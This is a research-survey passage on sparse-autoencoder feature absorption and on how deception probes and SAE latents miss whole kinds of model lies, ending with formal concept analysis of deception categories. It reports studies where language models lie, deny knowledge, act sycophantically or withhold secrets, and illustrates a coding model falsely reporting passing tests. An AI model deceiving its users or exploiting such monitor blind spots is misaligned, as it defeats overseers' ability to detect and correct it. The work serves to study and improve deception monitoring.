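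The metric probably undercounts absorption. It doesn't count a token if a main latent fires even faintly, so it misses soft absorption. It also misses cases in which two or more latents share the parent's direction about equally. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because, around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything.

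### Measuring without ablation

SAEBench, the benchmark suite that Karvonen and colleagues developed, replaces ablation with a calculation on the activations. Let $u$ be the probe direction, scaled to length 1, and let $d_j$ be the direction that latent $j$ writes. The activation $x$ contains an amount $x \cdot u$ of the letter's direction, and latent $j$ supplies $z_j\,(d_j \cdot u)$ of it. Let $M$ be the amount that the main latents supply together and $A$ the amount that the absorbing latents supply. If $M$ is less than $x \cdot u$, the token's score is

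$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The benchmark averages the scores over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

This version includes soft absorption. In one row of the toy experiment on varying strengths, the parent latent supplied 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child latent about 0.78. The new version would score this case 0.78, whereas the original metric would record no absorption because the parent latent fired. It also counts absorption shared among several latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs most cases were soft, shared or both. The new version needs no ablation, so it works at every layer.

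The drawback is that a high score is no longer evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent. A latent may overlap with the probe direction for an unrelated reason, and in the settings that Karvonen and colleagues published, any active latent with a positive overlap counts as absorbing. Suppose an activation contains 10 units of the S direction, of which the main latent supplies 8, and fifty unrelated latents each add 0.05. The score is 2.5/10.5, or about 24%, even though no absorption has occurred.

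Other papers use stricter settings. *AbsTopK* (2025) requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 and a contribution of at least 40% of the letter's direction, and describes these as the original SAEBench settings. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also attribute both thresholds to SAEBench. With these thresholds, the score in the example above would be zero. Two papers that both report SAEBench absorption may therefore have measured different things.

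*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how much the choice of thresholds can matter. It reports both "mean absorption", a fractional score like the one above, and "full absorption", the share of tokens on which every main latent is silent and another latent supplies at least 40% of the direction. For a Top-K SAE trained on GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 60, full absorption was 22.0% and mean absorption was 11.6%. If both measures used the same thresholds, the mean could not be the lower of the two, because a fully absorbed token has a fractional score of 1. But the mean counted only latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, while the threshold for full absorption was 0.025. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents typically have similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 probably excludes many of them.

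Researchers have also done little to test whether the absorption score is reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six other SAEBench metrics and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. He left out absorption because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

### Rates in standard SAEs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Among the Gemma SAEs, wider or sparser ones had higher absorption rates. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increased with width in Gemma-2-9B SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents.

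Zhang, Lin and colleagues report absorption rates for 36 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a criterion close to full absorption. Half were ReLU SAEs, the standard form, and half were Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $K$ most active latents on each token. Averaged over the letters, absorption was 22–32% in the widest Top-K SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in Top-K SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in the ReLU SAEs.

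A higher L0 thus seems to be an easy cure, but the main latent's precision shows the price:

| Top-K SAE | Tokens absorbed | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The absorption figures here pool the tokens of all letters, so common letters count for more than in the averages above. At an L0 of 640, a letter's main latent fires on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. It has no absorption, but it is useless for detecting a single letter. The narrow SAE has the best F1 score, although it has slightly more absorption than the wide one at an L0 of 160. A developer who chose an SAE by its absorption rate alone could easily get a worse monitor.

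The effect of L0 may not hold everywhere. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on GPT-2, full absorption in batch top-k SAEs with 24,576 latents rose from 14.8% to 28.1% as L0 went from 60 to 240, while in ordinary Top-K SAEs it fell from 22.0% to 17.8%. The reason for the difference from Gemma is unclear, since the models, layers and training data all differ.

The same paper tested a published SAE for Mistral-7B with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 285. Full absorption was 17.0% and mean absorption was 66.1%. If the fractional score is roughly right, the main latents in this SAE rarely fail to activate, but other latents carry much of the letter's direction. Mean absorption matters more for a monitor with a high alarm threshold.

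### How many misses are due to absorption?

A latent can miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens. Across all their SAEs, only 19% of the test tokens these latents missed were absorbed.

The share of misses due to absorption depends heavily on the SAE. In the Top-K SAEs with at least 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less, absorption accounted for 50–71% of the misses by the main latents. ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 lacked a latent for the letter, and their main latents fired on only 9–70% of its tokens, with no other latent firing in their place on the rest.

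A latent can also miss words because the model encodes the feature weakly. Latents for the first letters B and M often missed Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-*. Of the 327 such verbs that the probe classified correctly but the main latent missed, only 7 were absorbed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the other 320 misses to the model's weak encoding of these words' first letters. To diagnose absorption, a developer therefore has to show that another latent carries the missing direction, in addition to finding low recall on one kind of input.

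### What does the absorbing?

In the toy explanation of absorption, the child latent's concept lies entirely within the parent's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found absorbing latents whose concepts only partly overlap the parent's. In one Top-K SAE with 4,000 latents, the main latent for tokens starting with S missed 682 test tokens, of which 486 were absorbed. Latent 2108 alone absorbed 306 of them. It fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "stasis" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S.

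This was typical. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half the tokens on which an absorbing latent fired did not start with the letter in question. The researchers conclude that absorption happens between overlapping concepts, and that the SAE uses the more specific one where they overlap. They also report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired mainly where its main latent did. That result is less informative, because absorption stops the main latent from firing on the shared tokens.

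This means that the gaps in a broad monitor need not match subtypes of the concept. For example, a latent for financial reports could absorb deception in financial reports, even though most financial reports are honest. A test set that covered only recognised types of deception might not reveal this gap.

Adding one or two latents to the monitor may not fix the problem either. Although latent 2108 absorbed hundreds of tokens, absorption in wider SAEs was spread across many latents. In the Top-K SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents on average, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

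### Beyond spelling

A method that found absorption without labels would extend these measurements to any concept. Researchers have tried to find it in Gemma-2-2B by looking for pairs of latents that never fire on the same token but have similar effects on a later SAE when ablated. "Starts with S" and "short" should form such a pair. The similarity score did not separate absorption from other cases, and convincing examples of absorption appeared at both high and low scores. Some pairs were unrelated. Others had not fired together in about a million prompts but did so when the researchers wrote a suitable one. Latents for two related tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama", would also pass the test without any absorption.

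Measuring absorption therefore still seems to require labels, but it may not require a probe. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted the tokens on which a more specific latent for the letter fired and no main latent did. Across their Top-K SAEs, this count correlated with the probe-based measure at 0.975. Anyone with labelled examples of a broad concept could make the same count, although nobody has shown that it works as well for other concepts.

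The two metrics can disagree on other tasks. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák applied both to the task of identifying whether a word is capitalised. On Gemma-2-2B, a version of the projection metric that looks for one dominant latent reported absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation metric found none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B or in 273 on Gemma-2-9B. The larger model answered correctly 91% of the time, so an inability to do the task does not explain the absence of detected absorption. The ablation metric did detect absorption for spelling at the same layer, at a rate of 4.5%.

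Dvořák concludes that the projection metric seems to over-report absorption. This is a single-author post about one property, and the confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% slightly overlap. The ablation metric could instead be under-reporting, because it requires a single dominant replacement and so would miss absorption by several latents. Dvořák himself suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation in this way. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a projection score on a new concept as proof that the model uses the absorbing latent.

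The best evidence on absorption for concepts defined by meaning rather than spelling comes from *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. It measured absorption in GPT-2 for ten families of 4 to 16 concepts each: weekdays, months, seasons, countries, US cities, languages, numbers, colours, directions and animals. A probe identified the family from activations on ordinary text, and the rest of the measurement followed the first-letter procedure. At an L0 of 120, full absorption was 25.0% in top-k SAEs and 29.6% in batch top-k SAEs, compared with first-letter rates of 22.8% and 21.4% in the same SAEs. Mean absorption was above 50% in both.

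These numbers are rough. Over three runs, the standard deviation for full absorption was 14.4 percentage points in the Top-K SAEs. Some of what was counted as absorption may be ordinary splitting, because a latent for a rare family member can add less than 0.03 to the F1 score and so not be counted among the main latents. Without ablation, we don't know whether GPT-2 uses the absorbing latents. But the figures suggest that absorption is not limited to spelling.

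None of these studies measured absorption for deception or any other safety-relevant concept, and no such measurement has turned up elsewhere. The largest model in any of them is Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

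## Do detectors of deception miss kinds of deception, and is absorption the cause?

In published tests, supervised deception probes miss whole kinds of lies. Absorption cannot explain this, because these probes do not use an SAE. SAE latents labelled as deception also fail to activate during many lies, but the tests do not show why.

### Three causes of a miss

Suppose a monitor catches invented facts but misses false reports of finished work. If it relies on an SAE latent, the cause could be absorption. Alternatively, the model may have no direction shared by both kinds of deception, or the training labels or the latent's description may never have covered false reports.

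A small example shows how the last two differ. Let honest responses have an activation of zero, invented facts an activation $a$, and false reports an activation $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A probe trained only on invented facts reads the direction $a$ and gives false reports a score of $a \cdot b = 0$. A probe trained on both kinds can read $a+b$ instead:

$$(a+b)\cdot a = 1, \qquad (a+b)\cdot b = 1$$

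The joint probe catches both kinds of deception, even though this model has no general feature for deception. Its success therefore shows that better labels would fix the monitor, but not that the model represents deception as one thing. If $b$ were $-a$, no linear probe could flag both kinds without also flagging honest responses, because any direction that raised the score of one kind would lower the score of the other.

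These observations would help to tell the causes apart:

| Cause | Probe trained on the other kinds | One probe trained on all kinds | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Catches the missed kind | Catches every kind | Another latent writes the general direction when the general latent is silent |
| No shared direction | Misses it | Still misses at least one kind | No single latent can track the whole category |
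| Labels or descriptions too narrow | Often misses it | Catches every kind | The labelled latent tracks something narrower than its label suggests |

In all three cases, a probe trained directly on the missed kind of deception should detect it. If it doesn't, the chosen layer may not encode the information linearly, or the labels may be wrong.

### What supervised probes miss

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception from a taxonomy published in 1991. The types are white lies, exaggeration, evasion, bluffs, concealment, pretense, tricks, impersonation, counterfeits, forgery, dishonesty under pressure, backstabbing, false alarms, hoaxes, partial truths and overt lies.

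For each type of deception, the researchers had a language model write an honest and a deceptive system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation). The deceptive prompt for concealment told the model to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context. The researchers then fed Gemma 2 9B the same short factual statements under both prompts and trained a logistic regression probe to predict from the layer 20 activations which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. They also trained a baseline probe using prompts that only told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person.

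Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that honest responses tended to score higher. The baseline averaged 0.689 on ten existing datasets. Its highest score was 0.984, on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something, and its lowest was 0.374, on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knows. The probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on that dataset. Choosing the best type probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe.

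The 0.797 is biased upward because the researchers chose the best type probe for each dataset using the same data they scored it on. They therefore also split each dataset in half, chose the best type probe on one half and ranked it on the other half. Over ten random splits, the chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time (chance is 6.25%) and in the top three 67% of the time. The best probe for a dataset is fairly stable, but a developer would need labelled examples from that dataset to find it.

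The probes would be more useful if a developer could choose one knowing only the type of deception. To test this, the researchers generated new responses with and without each type of deception and ran every probe on every set. The matching probe was in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the baseline for 12.

Many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so part of what they detect is probably common to several types of deception. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. The probe for counterfeits, meaning made-up sources, did not group with any others.

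It is hard to say why the other matching probes failed, because the model never evaded or concealed anything in the probes' training data. It received a plain factual statement every time, and only the prompt changed. An evasion probe trained this way might miss real evasions even if the model has a direction for them. When the researchers trained probes on part of each evaluation dataset and tested them on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore separate honest from deceptive responses, although a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks.

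Most of this training data comes from models that were told to lie, whereas a deployed model would usually deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a scenario and a fact, then asked about the fact. Instructed prompts also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. Spontaneous prompts only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged the response.

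Probes that only had to separate honest from deceptive responses transferred fairly well. Those trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses) of 0.980 on instructed deception. In the other direction the best result was 0.893, compared with 0.934 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. Classifiers that also had to name the kind of deception did much worse in one direction:

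| Training data | Test data | Fabrications correct | Omissions correct | Honest responses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

The 16% and 39% show that a classifier can be perfect on instructed lies and fail on the same two kinds, fabrications and omissions, when the model lies unprompted. They are not quite recall figures for deception, because a fabrication that the classifier labels an omission also counts as an error. They also don't show whether a probe trained only on fabrications would catch omissions.

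The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. They overlap, but a probe along the instructed direction picks up only about half of the shift that a spontaneous lie causes. A threshold set on instructed lies could therefore be too high for spontaneous ones.

Other probes have missed a kind of lie almost completely. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves. These are the results for a logistic regression probe about two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1:

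| Kind of lie | Recall | AUROC | Recall of a probe trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The probes in the last column had an advantage because they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. The 0.76 also overstates the probe's performance. Its AUROC was 0.31, which means honest answers tended to score higher than lies, so the probe presumably flagged many honest answers too.

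The last row does not necessarily mean that the model's representation of these lies is reversed, because the result can depend on the layer probed. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of lie in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained with the benchmark's recipe had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

Yet the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, even though it ranked most of the lies above the honest answers in the same dataset. A detector can therefore miss a whole kind of lie because of its threshold, even when its direction ranks most lies of that kind above honest answers.

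Even the good ranking may have little to do with deception. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a response denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector from role-play by characters who deny what they know. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

### Do the missed kinds share a direction with the others?

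We can test this by training one probe on all the kinds together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues did so with Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

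In one of them, sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question on its own, correctly or incorrectly, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers count its true statements as lies. A probe trained on all the data performed about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. So the earlier probes failed because their training data was too narrow, and a single direction could detect every kind of deception tested.

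This does not show that the model has a single deception feature. After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues could still train accurate probes for individual kinds of deception, and these performed at about chance on the other kinds. When they steered a smaller Llama model by adding directions to its activations, most of the specific directions made it favour correct answers more, while the general one made it favour them slightly less. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, like $a+b$ in the example above. Such a direction could detect the kinds of deception in its training data and still miss a new one.

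Training on several kinds of deception can help detect unseen kinds, but results differ. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all the datasets except the one they were tested on averaged 0.850. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best of the training sets they compared. The mixture came from a synthetic dataset that differed considerably from the test scenarios, which may be why it did not help.

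*Rift* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a shared direction. It reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. But translating a lie does not change what kind of lie it is, so this is weak evidence that the probe would detect kinds missing from its training data. Transfer between ways of eliciting a lie was less reliable, with an average AUROC of 0.821.

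There may also be kinds of deception that no amount of joint training helps detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, expect that simpler forms of deception will generally rely on separate mechanisms. They compare the harder cases to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may have no internal feature for it, because each move comes from a general search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior with no common cause inside the model.

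The evidence so far suggests that supervised probes fail more often because their training data is narrow than because different kinds of deception lack a shared direction. When researchers trained a probe on a missed kind of deception, it could usually detect that kind, and in Ying and colleagues' experiments, one probe could detect all the kinds.

### Do latents labelled "deception" fire when a model lies?

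DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this with a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and wins if the other players elect it. The model is asked directly which side it is on, and all 38 models tested lied at least once.

The researchers then ran lies from the game through Gemma Scope SAEs and checked latents whose automatically generated labels mentioned deception. Four of them, labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts", did not fire on most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The game is about secret roles, though, so this latent might fire just as often when a player tells the truth.

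Absorption could produce this result. If more specific latents for bluffing in games or concealing one's identity had absorbed a general deception direction, the latent labelled "deception and betrayal" would not activate. A simpler explanation, judging by the labels, is that these latents detect something other than whether the model is lying. A latent for misinformation in the news would not be expected to activate on a lie about which faction a player belongs to. Even "deception and betrayal" may describe a latent that responds to text *about* deception, such as a story in which one character betrays another.

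DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test for absorption. To do so, they would have needed a probe that detected deception in the lies where the labelled latents did not activate. They could then have checked the other latents as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". Without such a probe, we don't know whether Gemma has a general deception direction for any latent to absorb.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 hand-picked latents up or down, many of them labelled as related to deception. It kept lying, except in a few cases, such as when they suppressed three latents at once and the text became much less coherent. Absorption could explain this too, because turning down one latent would leave the deception direction in place wherever other latents added it, but wrong labels could also explain it. The failure to control lying is also weak evidence about detection.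 In Luikham's experiments, the directions that best controlled spontaneous deception came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect it.

Other studies chose latents by their activity instead of their labels. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two latents in each layer whose activity differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. At layers 16 and 32, these latents clearly separated the two kinds of instruction. Latents can therefore carry a usable signal even if their labels do not reveal it. But these latents may respond only to the instruction to deceive, so it is unclear whether they would fire when a model lies without being told to.

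Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output instead of rebuilding its input. They found 112 features in Qwen3-4B that could switch the model between revealing and withholding a secret key. Suppressing the ten most common made the model reveal the key in every case where it had withheld it.

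However, every prompt told the model that the key had to stay hidden, so the researchers defined deception as withholding information on request. The two most influential features concerned confidentiality and obscuring information. The experiment is good evidence that these features affect secret-keeping, but it covered only one kind of deception, so it could not show which other kinds they miss. Lim and colleagues also did not test for absorption.

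### When is a response deceptive?

To count how often a detector misses each kind of deception, researchers need to know which responses are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal, and describes three problems with labelling it.

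Behaviour can mislead without any strategy behind it. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. Telling a reflex from a strategy requires experiments on how the behaviour changes when the target's beliefs change. A detector of strategic deception that doesn't flag a reflex has arguably made no mistake.

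Another problem is role-play. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The researchers asked several Gemini models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use, and the models rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemma 3 did not show this difference.

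Five of the ten datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used come from MASK, so some of the variation between datasets could reflect how seriously the model took the scenario, as well as the type of deception.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They argue that its claim to be Qwen may be better described as an honest mistake. Their set-up resembles the convincing game in Liars' Bench, the dataset on which the probe of Moustafa and colleagues had a recall of 0.99. A high score on such data might therefore not be evidence that a probe detects lies.

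Some researchers avoid the question of intent by detecting lies instead. Al Zami and colleagues, following Liars' Bench, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is not under pressure. This is easier to check, but Smith and colleagues point out that role-play and changed beliefs complicate this definition too. Researchers can also have a language model judge the responses. Luikham compared such a judge with his own ratings of 120 responses, and they agreed on 85% of the labels for fabrication and 82% of those for omission. The judge sometimes labeled a response only as a fabrication when it was also an omission, which is a particular problem for measuring recall for each kind of deception.

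### How average recall hides a blind spot

Even with perfect labels, overall recall depends on how common each kind of deception is. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the deceptive cases and the detector's recall on it is $r_k$, the overall recall is

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, r_k$$

Suppose a detector catches every lie except those of one kind, which it always misses. If that kind makes up 5% of the deceptive test cases, overall recall is 95%. If it makes up 60% of the deceptive cases in use, the same detector has a recall of 40%:

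$$R_{\text{test}} = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95, \qquad R_{\text{use}} = 0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0 = 0.40$$

These numbers are close to real ones. The probe of Moustafa and colleagues had a recall of 99% on the convincing game and 0% on denials of hazardous knowledge. If 95% of a test set came from the convincing game and 5% were denials, the probe's overall recall would be 94%. If only 40% came from the game and the rest were denials, it would be just under 40%.

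Using the monitor can change the mix of deceptive responses. Imagine that 95 of every 100 deceptive responses are of kinds the monitor catches and 5 are of a kind it misses. The developer uses the flags to retrain the model, which cuts the first group by 90%, to 9.5, and leaves the second unchanged. Deceptive responses have fallen from 100 to 14.5, but the monitor's recall has also fallen, from 95% to about 66% (9.5 of 14.5). The developer would see only a 90% drop in flags.

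## What does a concept lattice show that a list of latents does not?

A list of latents gives each latent a label and perhaps some top examples. It doesn't record how the labels relate to each other, so a reader can't tell from it that a latent that fires on two kinds of deception should also fire on a third. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, derives such relations from a table of examples and their properties.

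### From a table to concepts

Rudolf Wille founded formal concept analysis in 1982 with *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (reprinted in 2009). He wanted to make an abstract part of algebra useful to people outside it. The method starts with a formal context, which consists of a set $G$ of objects, a set $M$ of attributes, and a table with a cross wherever an object has an attribute. *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies* (Wille, 2005) gives an example in which the objects are 22 English words for bodies of water and the eight attributes include natural, running and temporary.

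Two operations, the derivation operators, do all the work. One takes a set $A$ of objects to the attributes they all share. The other takes a set $B$ of attributes to the objects that have all of them:

$$A' = \{m \in M : \text{every object in } A \text{ has } m\}$$

$$B' = \{g \in G : g \text{ has every attribute in } B\}$$

Applying one after the other gives the closure $A''$, which always contains $A$ and may contain more. Repeating the process adds nothing. For example, "lake" and "sea" share the attributes natural, stagnant and constant. "Tarn", "pool" and "lagoon" are the only other words with all three, so the closure adds them.

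A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ in which $A' = B$ and $B' = A$. The set of objects $A$ is its extent, and the set of attributes $B$ is its intent. Those five words and three attributes make up a formal concept, although English has no everyday name for it. *Formal Concept Analysis* (Ganter and Stumme, 2003) traces this two-part description of a concept back to the seventeenth-century Port-Royal Logic.

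One concept lies below another if its extent is contained in the other's, which is the same as saying that its intent contains the other's:

$$(A_1, B_1) \le (A_2, B_2) \iff A_1 \subseteq A_2 \iff B_1 \supseteq B_2$$

Any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept below both, and a join, the most specific concept above both:

$$(A_1,B_1)\wedge(A_2,B_2) = \big(A_1\cap A_2,\ (B_1\cup B_2)''\big)$$

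$$(A_1,B_1)\vee(A_2,B_2) = \big((A_1\cup A_2)'',\ B_1\cap B_2\big)$$

The concept lattice is the set of all formal concepts of the table in this order.

### A lattice for deception

Here is a small table for deception. The attributes are K (the model knows the truth), I (it intends to cause a false belief), F (it states a falsehood) and W (it withholds information).

| Response | K | I | F | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
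| Fabrication | × | × | × | |
| Misleading omission | × | × | | × |
| Misleading truth | × | × | | |
| Honest error | | | × | |
| Kept secret | × | | | × |

Suppose some of a coding model's tests have failed. Reporting that they all passed would be a fabrication. Listing only the tests that passed, so that the user thinks all of them did, would be a misleading omission. A misleading truth could be a full report of the failures in jargon that the model expects the user to misread as success. In an honest error, the model is mistaken, and in a kept secret, it openly declines to reveal something, such as a password.

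To find the concepts, we take every set of attributes that some group of rows has in common. Fabrication and misleading omission share {K, I}, for example, while fabrication and kept secret share only {K}. Adding the full set of attributes, which no row has, gives eight concepts:

| Intent | Extent | Possible name |
|---|---|---|
| none | all five | response |
| K | fabrication, misleading omission, misleading truth, kept secret | informed response |
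| F | fabrication, honest error | falsehood |
| K, I | fabrication, misleading omission, misleading truth | deception |
| K, W | misleading omission, kept secret | withholding |
| K, I, F | fabrication | fabrication |
| K, I, W | misleading omission | misleading omission |
| K, I, F, W | none | |

Deception is the concept with intent {K, I}. Fabrication is the meet of deception and falsehood and lies directly below both. A tree cannot show this because each item has only one parent. It could put fabrication under both only if one of them contained the other, and neither does, since some falsehoods are honest errors and some deceptions are misleading truths. Some work on SAEs does allow several parents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a graph instead of a tree.

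Fabrication's second parent, falsehood, matters for absorption. In the spelling experiments, absorbing latents often represented concepts that only partly overlapped the general one, such as "st" anywhere in a token. Falsehood also partly overlaps deception, so a latent for falsehood could absorb deception on fabrications. A tester who looked only at latents for subtypes of deception would miss that latent.

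Misleading truth has no concept of its own. Its only attributes are K and I, which all deception in the table shares, so the smallest category that includes it is deception as a whole. To describe misleading truths separately, we would need another attribute, such as "everything stated is true".

### Closure as a test for holes

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires on misleading omissions and misleading truths but not on the other three kinds of response. These two kinds share {K, I}, and three kinds have both attributes:

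$$\{\text{omission},\ \text{misleading truth}\}'' = \{K, I\}' = \{\text{fabrication},\ \text{omission},\ \text{misleading truth}\}$$

The closure adds fabrication, which is the hole. Every combination of the four attributes that covers the two kinds the latent detects also covers fabrication. Either the latent has a gap, or it tracks a property that the table leaves out.

The test gives different results for other firing patterns:

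| Latent fires on | Shared attributes | Closure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, misleading truth | K, I | misleading omission |
| Fabrication, misleading omission | K, I | misleading truth |
| Misleading truth only | K, I | fabrication, misleading omission |
| Fabrication only | K, I, F | nothing |
| Misleading omission, misleading truth, honest error | none | fabrication, kept secret |

If we already know that a latent is supposed to detect deception, we can compare its firing pattern with the deception row, without using closure. Closure also works when we don't know what a latent is supposed to detect, so a program could run the test on thousands of unlabelled latents and list those whose firing patterns match no concept in the table.

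But a latent can pass this test and still be a bad deception monitor. If other latents have absorbed misleading omissions and misleading truths, the "deception" latent fires only on fabrications. That set is already closed, so the test detects no hole. The shared attributes {K, I, F} reveal the problem because they describe fabrication rather than deception. A developer should therefore compare the intent with the label as well as look for added objects.

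Nor does a hole prove absorption. As with "short", the developer still has to find another latent that supplies the missing direction.

### A lattice made from the latents

The closure test uses attributes that people have chosen. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, whose counts of absorbed first letters appeared earlier, also build a lattice in which the SAE's own latents are the attributes. The objects are inputs, and an input has a latent as an attribute if the latent fires on it. For a human concept $C$, meaning a set of inputs, $f(C)$ is the set of latents that fire on every input in $C$. For a set of latents $L$, $g(L)$ is the set of inputs on which they all fire. The closure

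$$E_C = g(f(C))$$

is then the smallest set of inputs containing $C$ that the SAE can pick out by requiring certain latents to fire together. The SAE represents $C$ exactly when $E_C = C$ and at least one latent fires on all of $C$.

The two dictionaries for animals and dogs give different closures of "animal". In the faithful dictionary, the parent latent fires on every animal and on nothing else, so the closure is the set of all animals. In the absorbing dictionary, no latent fires on every animal, because the parent latent does not fire on dogs and the mixed latent does not fire on other animals. $f(C)$ is therefore empty, so inputs have no condition to meet and the closure is the set of all inputs, including those without animals.

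The shape of the lattice changes too. The concept for dogs lies below the concept for animals in the faithful dictionary, but beside the concept for other animals in the absorbing one. A list would contain two latents in either case, perhaps labeled "animal" and "dog".

However, this lattice combines latents only by requiring all of them to fire. A monitor could instead flag an input when *either* latent fires, which would catch every animal in the absorbing dictionary. A bad closure therefore means that no single latent or joint firing of latents picks out the category, but the SAE may still contain the information.

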